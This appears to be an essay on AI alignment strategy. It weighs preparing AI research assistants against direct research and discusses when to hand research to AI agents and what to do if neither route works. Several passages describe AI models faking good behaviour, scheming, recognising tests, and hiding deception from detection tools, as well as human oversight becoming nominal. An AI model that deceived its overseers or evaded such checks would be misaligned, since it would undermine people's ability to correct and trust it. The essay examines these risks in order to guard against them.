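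Some preparation has to start early because AI will not speed it up much. Hobbhahn's examples are physical security, changes in a company's culture, and internal agreement to give safety work enough computing power. He expects AI systems as good as top researchers to supersede almost everything else people prepare. That other preparation would still give researchers a head start of months or years, so they could use each system to make the next one safer.

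Without early preparation, much of the benefit of AI assistants could be lost. *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* quotes Greenblatt's estimate, which he calls quite optimistic, of one year with assistants that triple the pace of research and another with assistants that raise it tenfold. Those two years would produce 13 years of work, 11 more than without assistants. Greenblatt thinks delays, safety overhead and the difficulty of speeding up safety work might halve the benefit, leaving about six extra years. If preparation kept even a tenth of the 11 extra years from being lost, it would add more than a year of research.

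### A hundred researchers with two years to prepare

Suppose 100 researchers have two years before capable assistants arrive. If they all do direct work, they complete 200 researcher-years, and the assistants then double their pace. If half of them prepare for the assistants instead, the group completes only 100 researcher-years of direct work, but the assistants then make it 3.6 times as fast. With a gap of *g* years, the totals are

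all direct: 200 + 200*g*

half on preparation: 100 + 360*g*.

| Plan | 3-month gap | 7.5-month gap | 12-month gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All direct | 250 | 325 | 400 |
| Half on preparation | 190 | 325 | 460 |

The plans break even at 7.5 months, when the faster pace has offset the 100 researcher-years of direct work the group gave up. The number of researchers does not affect this point, because it multiplies the loss and the gain equally.

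If the gap is equally likely to last three months or 12 months, both plans produce 325 researcher-years on average. A small chance of a long gap can make preparation the more productive plan on average. With an 80% chance of three months and a 20% chance of 30 months, preparation produces an average of 352 researcher-years and direct work produces 340.

But averages are a poor guide if alignment takes a fixed amount of work and anything less fails. If it takes 240 researcher-years, the all-direct plan succeeds whether the gap lasts 3 months or 12, while preparation succeeds only if it lasts 12. If it takes 450, only preparation with a 12-month gap can succeed. So people who think alignment needs relatively little further work have reason to prefer direct research, and those who think it needs much more have reason to bet on assistants. If it takes 1,000 researcher-years, neither plan is enough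 without more time.

### The weakest assumptions

The gain from preparation is the figure with the least evidence behind it. If assistants do their share ten times as fast as people, raising the speed-up from 2 to 3.6 requires cutting the people's share of the work from 44% to 20%. Nobody has shown that two years of preparation would achieve this. If preparation raised the speed-up only to 2.5, the gap would have to last two years for preparation to be worthwhile, compared with four months if the speed-up rose to 5.

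Companies may also do much of the preparation anyway. Greenblatt expects them to get AI to follow instructions on fairly short tasks that people can check, because customers want this. If commercial work alone raised the speed-up to 3, the break-even gap would grow from 7.5 to 20 months. Safety researchers should therefore prepare assistants for work that companies have less reason to improve, such as long projects whose results are hard to check.

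The example also treats preparation as all or nothing, although the first few people probably contribute the most. Suppose ten of the 100 researchers could achieve half the gain, raising the speed-up to 2.8. The group would complete 180 researcher-years of work before the assistants arrived and 280*g* afterwards. The total would be 250 researcher-years with a 3-month gap and 460 with a 12-month gap, matching the better of the two original plans each time. For any gap in between, this plan would complete more work than either. An uncertain gap is a good reason to start with a small preparation team and expand it only if it gets results.

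Other changes to the example pull in opposite directions:

- If preparation also avoids a three-month delay in putting assistants to work, the break-even gap falls to about 5.6 months.
- If half the work on preparation also counts as direct research, it falls to 3.75 months. Tests for deception, for instance, would serve both purposes.
- If there is a 25% chance that the assistants' research is worthless, the break-even gap rises to ten months, unless preparation reduces that chance.

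The two-year wait is out of date for measurable problems, since agents can already work on those. It better describes conceptual research, where no comparable results exist.

### Human work that keeps its value

Some projects are worth postponing. If a project takes people *P* months and assistants will make it *A* times as fast, waiting *w* months produces the result sooner whenever

*w* < *P*(1 − 1/*A*).

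For a 12-month project and a speed-up of 3.6, that means waiting up to about 8.7 months. One interpretability researcher, who studies the internal workings of AI models, has worried that the case for waiting applies to their own work, because future AI could do much of it and people might not need it to use early systems safely. Carlsmith similarly warns that trying to use AI for safety research before the models are good enough to help could waste time. But people can't postpone the research they need to trust the first assistants, however much faster the assistants would do it.

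People should not postpone designing tests. Hobbhahn expects researchers to face thousands of AI-generated proposals with little time to understand each one, so they will need measures that are hard to game. They also have to develop some tests before others. For example, they need ways to detect or reduce a model's awareness of being tested before they rely on tests of alignment.

Hobbhahn also suggests that some researchers should write detailed proposals for AI agents instead of carrying out projects themselves. The evidence for this is weaker, because Chen and colleagues found that agents did no better when they started from human proposals. But those agents were looking for ways to fix known failures on benchmarks that people had chosen, so the finding doesn't show that agents could have chosen the failures or recognised a bad benchmark. Human direction may still matter a great deal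 in deciding which problem to solve, even if it adds little to the search for a method.

Conceptual research should also keep its value for longer, because people need it to decide what the tests mean. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes how human work might change as automation advances. At first, people set the targets, judge whether results would hold outside the experiment, and decide whether the evidence as a whole is sufficient. Later, agents invent new measures and lines of research, and people act more like a funding body that evaluates results and allocates resources. People may lack the skill for this later role, since Bowkis and colleagues count steering a body of research among the tasks that people judge badly.

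Judging a whole body of evidence takes practice, and researchers could start now with smaller collections of AI-generated work. A team that waited until assistants had produced thousands of papers would have to learn the skill when it had the least time. The need for practice is a reason to keep experienced researchers involved in the experiments, even if agents could run them alone.

### When to rely on assistants more heavily

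If assistants keep improving, developers will eventually have to decide whether people should remain in the research process at all. Clymer calls handing the research over to AI "passing the buck", and it can happen without anyone deciding on it. If agents complete 10,000 four-hour tasks a day, they do the work of 5,000 people on eight-hour days, and a researcher who still approves their results does so without really reviewing them.

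Clymer compares handing the work over to AI agents with continued human oversight, which has its own risks because people make mistakes and leak secrets. He thinks handing over is safer if the agents are both more capable and more trustworthy than the people they replace. A developer could test capability by working with the agents for several months, or by removing recent AI research from their training data and seeing whether they rediscover the results faster than people did. Trustworthiness is harder to test because the agents must stay as safe as they appeared in tests while doing a much larger job.

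Clymer gives four arguments for trusting AI agents, which a developer could combine. The agents might be aligned and keep one another aligned, or a system of checks might prevent harm even if they weren't. A developer might also use closely supervised AI to study whether to hand work over to the agents, until more human work was unlikely to change the answer. The agents might also have incentives to behave, such as rewards for reporting one another. Several of these arguments fail if all the agents go wrong together. For example, a persuasive but harmful idea could spread through identical copies, whereas a human overseer might have noticed and stopped it.

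Yudkowsky objected that people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones have no obvious way to train an AI to produce good ones. He imagined a foundation that believes advanced AI is decades away and gives its essay prizes to the most reassuring entries. Training an AI on the foundation's prize decisions would reward reassurance, whether or not it was justified.

Clymer replied that developers should train AI to imitate the way good researchers improve their views over time, not just their current opinions. An accurate imitation of a researcher working for three months could help build and check one that works for six months, then 12, and eventually decades. Because each step is small, a sudden failure would probably mean the AI had been faking good behaviour. Clymer offered this chain as an illustration and didn't expect it to be efficient.

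Another commenter asked what developers should do when they detect such faking, since training against the warning signs might remove the signs but not the faking. Clymer suggested using a second detection tool to check whether training against the first had worked. The commenter replied that developers would mostly not know whether they had solved the problem or hidden it, and Clymer agreed that the process would be tricky. Clymer's trust condition is a sensible standard, but nobody can yet show that a system meets it. Even METR's favourable judgement of Anthropic's July models was based mainly on their limited capabilities.

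Ruling out deception wouldn't be enough either. One commenter compared an AI given a new type of task to a kind, well-behaved musician put in charge of an economy. The musician could make disastrous decisions even if the kindness was sincere.

Greenblatt's condition, the "Basin of Good Deference", requires competence as well as honesty. An AI is in the basin if it is aligned, wise and competent enough to improve its successors in all three respects without causing a catastrophe. The first system can have faults as long as later ones correct them.

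The total risk depends heavily on whether trustworthiness rises or falls from one generation to the next. Suppose the first handover to a new system has a 2% chance of ending in catastrophe. If the risk stays at 2%, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten handovers is about 18%. If the risk halves each time, the total stays below 4%, but if it grows by 50% each time, the total reaches about 96%. A developer therefore needs evidence about both the assistant itself and how well it would align its successor.

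Redwood Research's essay requires the first system to accept correction and shutdown, work honestly on problems whose answers people can't check, judge when to advance capabilities, and deal with outside dangers, including rival AI projects. Greenblatt thinks the judgement and research skill of top human experts would probably be enough. He would hand over to a system only slightly more capable than necessary, because more capable systems are harder to align and more likely to scheme.

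Greenblatt estimates that, given a good start, the AI systems would have perhaps a more than 90% chance of managing the risks, even with a lead of only about a month. But a good start requires people to have already ruled out scheming and built a system with sound judgement, so the estimate leaves out much of the difficulty. He is fairly confident that something like the basin exists but unsure how it works or how hard it would be to reach. Staying in it might take almost no extra research, or ten times as much research as developing the capabilities.

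Greenblatt suggests a long trial before a full handover. If the AI had five months for the real task, a developer could first test it for one month on a large but less dangerous project. At 50 times human speed, the AI would do about four years of work in that month, and the real task would be only five times as long as the trial. The main obstacle is checking the result, because people might need years to judge four years of conceptual research.

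### Signs that the balance should change

Developers can decide in advance which results would make them move effort away from assistants. In the example with a 12-month gap, preparation is worthwhile only if it raises the speed-up above 3. If the speed-up in trial projects stays below that level, the researchers preparing the assistants would do more good in direct work.

| Observation | What it suggests | Response |
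| --- | --- | --- |
| Preparation hardly speeds up comparable alignment projects | The expected speed-up is too high | More direct work |
| Assistants fail to reproduce unpublished conceptual research | Their skill doesn't extend to the hardest remaining problems | More direct conceptual work |
| Reviewers find a smaller share of planted errors | More bad research is getting through | Better tests, and fewer results accepted |
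| Capabilities research speeds up more than alignment research | Assistants are reducing the alignment work done in the gap | Slow capabilities research |
| Training removes one sign of deception, but a separate test still finds it | The training may have hidden the problem | Stop and investigate |
| A new model does worse than its predecessor on hard-to-check safety work | Successors may be becoming less trustworthy | Delay handoff and further scaling |

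Once the gap has begun, moving people back to direct work can't replace slowing down. In three months, 100 researchers working without assistants would complete only 25 researcher-years of work. If the gap was that short and the assistants turned out to be untrustworthy, the developer would need more time whatever its researchers worked on.

Greenblatt worries that developers will postpone handoff while still making AI more capable, because handoff sounds more frightening than building a stronger model. Keeping people in charge adds little safety if AI capabilities keep growing faster than people's ability to supervise them.

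### If neither route works

People might fail to build a trustworthy assistant, or its research might not be enough to align superintelligence. Carlsmith notes that alignment could still prove easy, or advanced AI could take much longer to arrive, but he doesn't think anyone should count on either. The alternatives people could choose all require holding AI back.

A long pause would give human researchers more time. In the earlier example, the direct route took 1,000 researcher-years, so 100 researchers would need ten years. That is as long as the lead in Greenblatt's Plan A, which depends on strong international cooperation. Governments would have to maintain the agreement for a decade and verify that nobody was secretly training more capable systems. If alignment were still unsolved by then, they would have to keep extending the pause, perhaps permanently.

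A leading company could also stop on its own, put all its resources into safety, and offer the results to whichever rival overtook it. This requires no agreement with anyone else, but the company's leaders would have to accept losing the race, and the rival might not use the research. The roadmap that accompanies *AI 2040* discusses this option but considers it quite unlikely that a company would take it.

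Enhancing human researchers might produce better alignment research without having to trust an AI's values. Carlsmith's examples include brain-computer interfaces and other biological interventions. These would take a long time to develop, and the enhanced people would still work at biological speeds, so a long pause would probably also be necessary.

Emulating human brains on computers could avoid the speed limit, because an emulated researcher could run faster than a person and be copied many times. The roadmap gives a guess, with very low confidence, that this would take three to five years once fairly powerful AI was available. Emulation would require a huge amount of AI labour and potentially trillions of dollars, and the roadmap describes it as almost hopeless for a company with a lead of only 1 to 12 months.

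If emulation took four years, 100 ordinary researchers would complete 400 of the 1,000 researcher-years needed in that time. A hundred emulated researchers working ten times as fast could do the other 600 in about seven months, so the pause would have to last just over four and a half years instead of ten. This assumes that the emulations think like the original people and remain stable at that speed.

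The case for enhancing humans also depends on why the other approaches failed. If people could not build an AI with trustworthy values, enhanced humans might help because they could have human-like values from the start. Carlsmith points out that if no amount of expert-level research could solve alignment, anyone relying on enhanced humans would need to explain why those humans would do better.

Limited AI assistants would remain useful either way. They could help argue for a pause, as Carlsmith expects, and work on brain emulation, as long as people could check the results.
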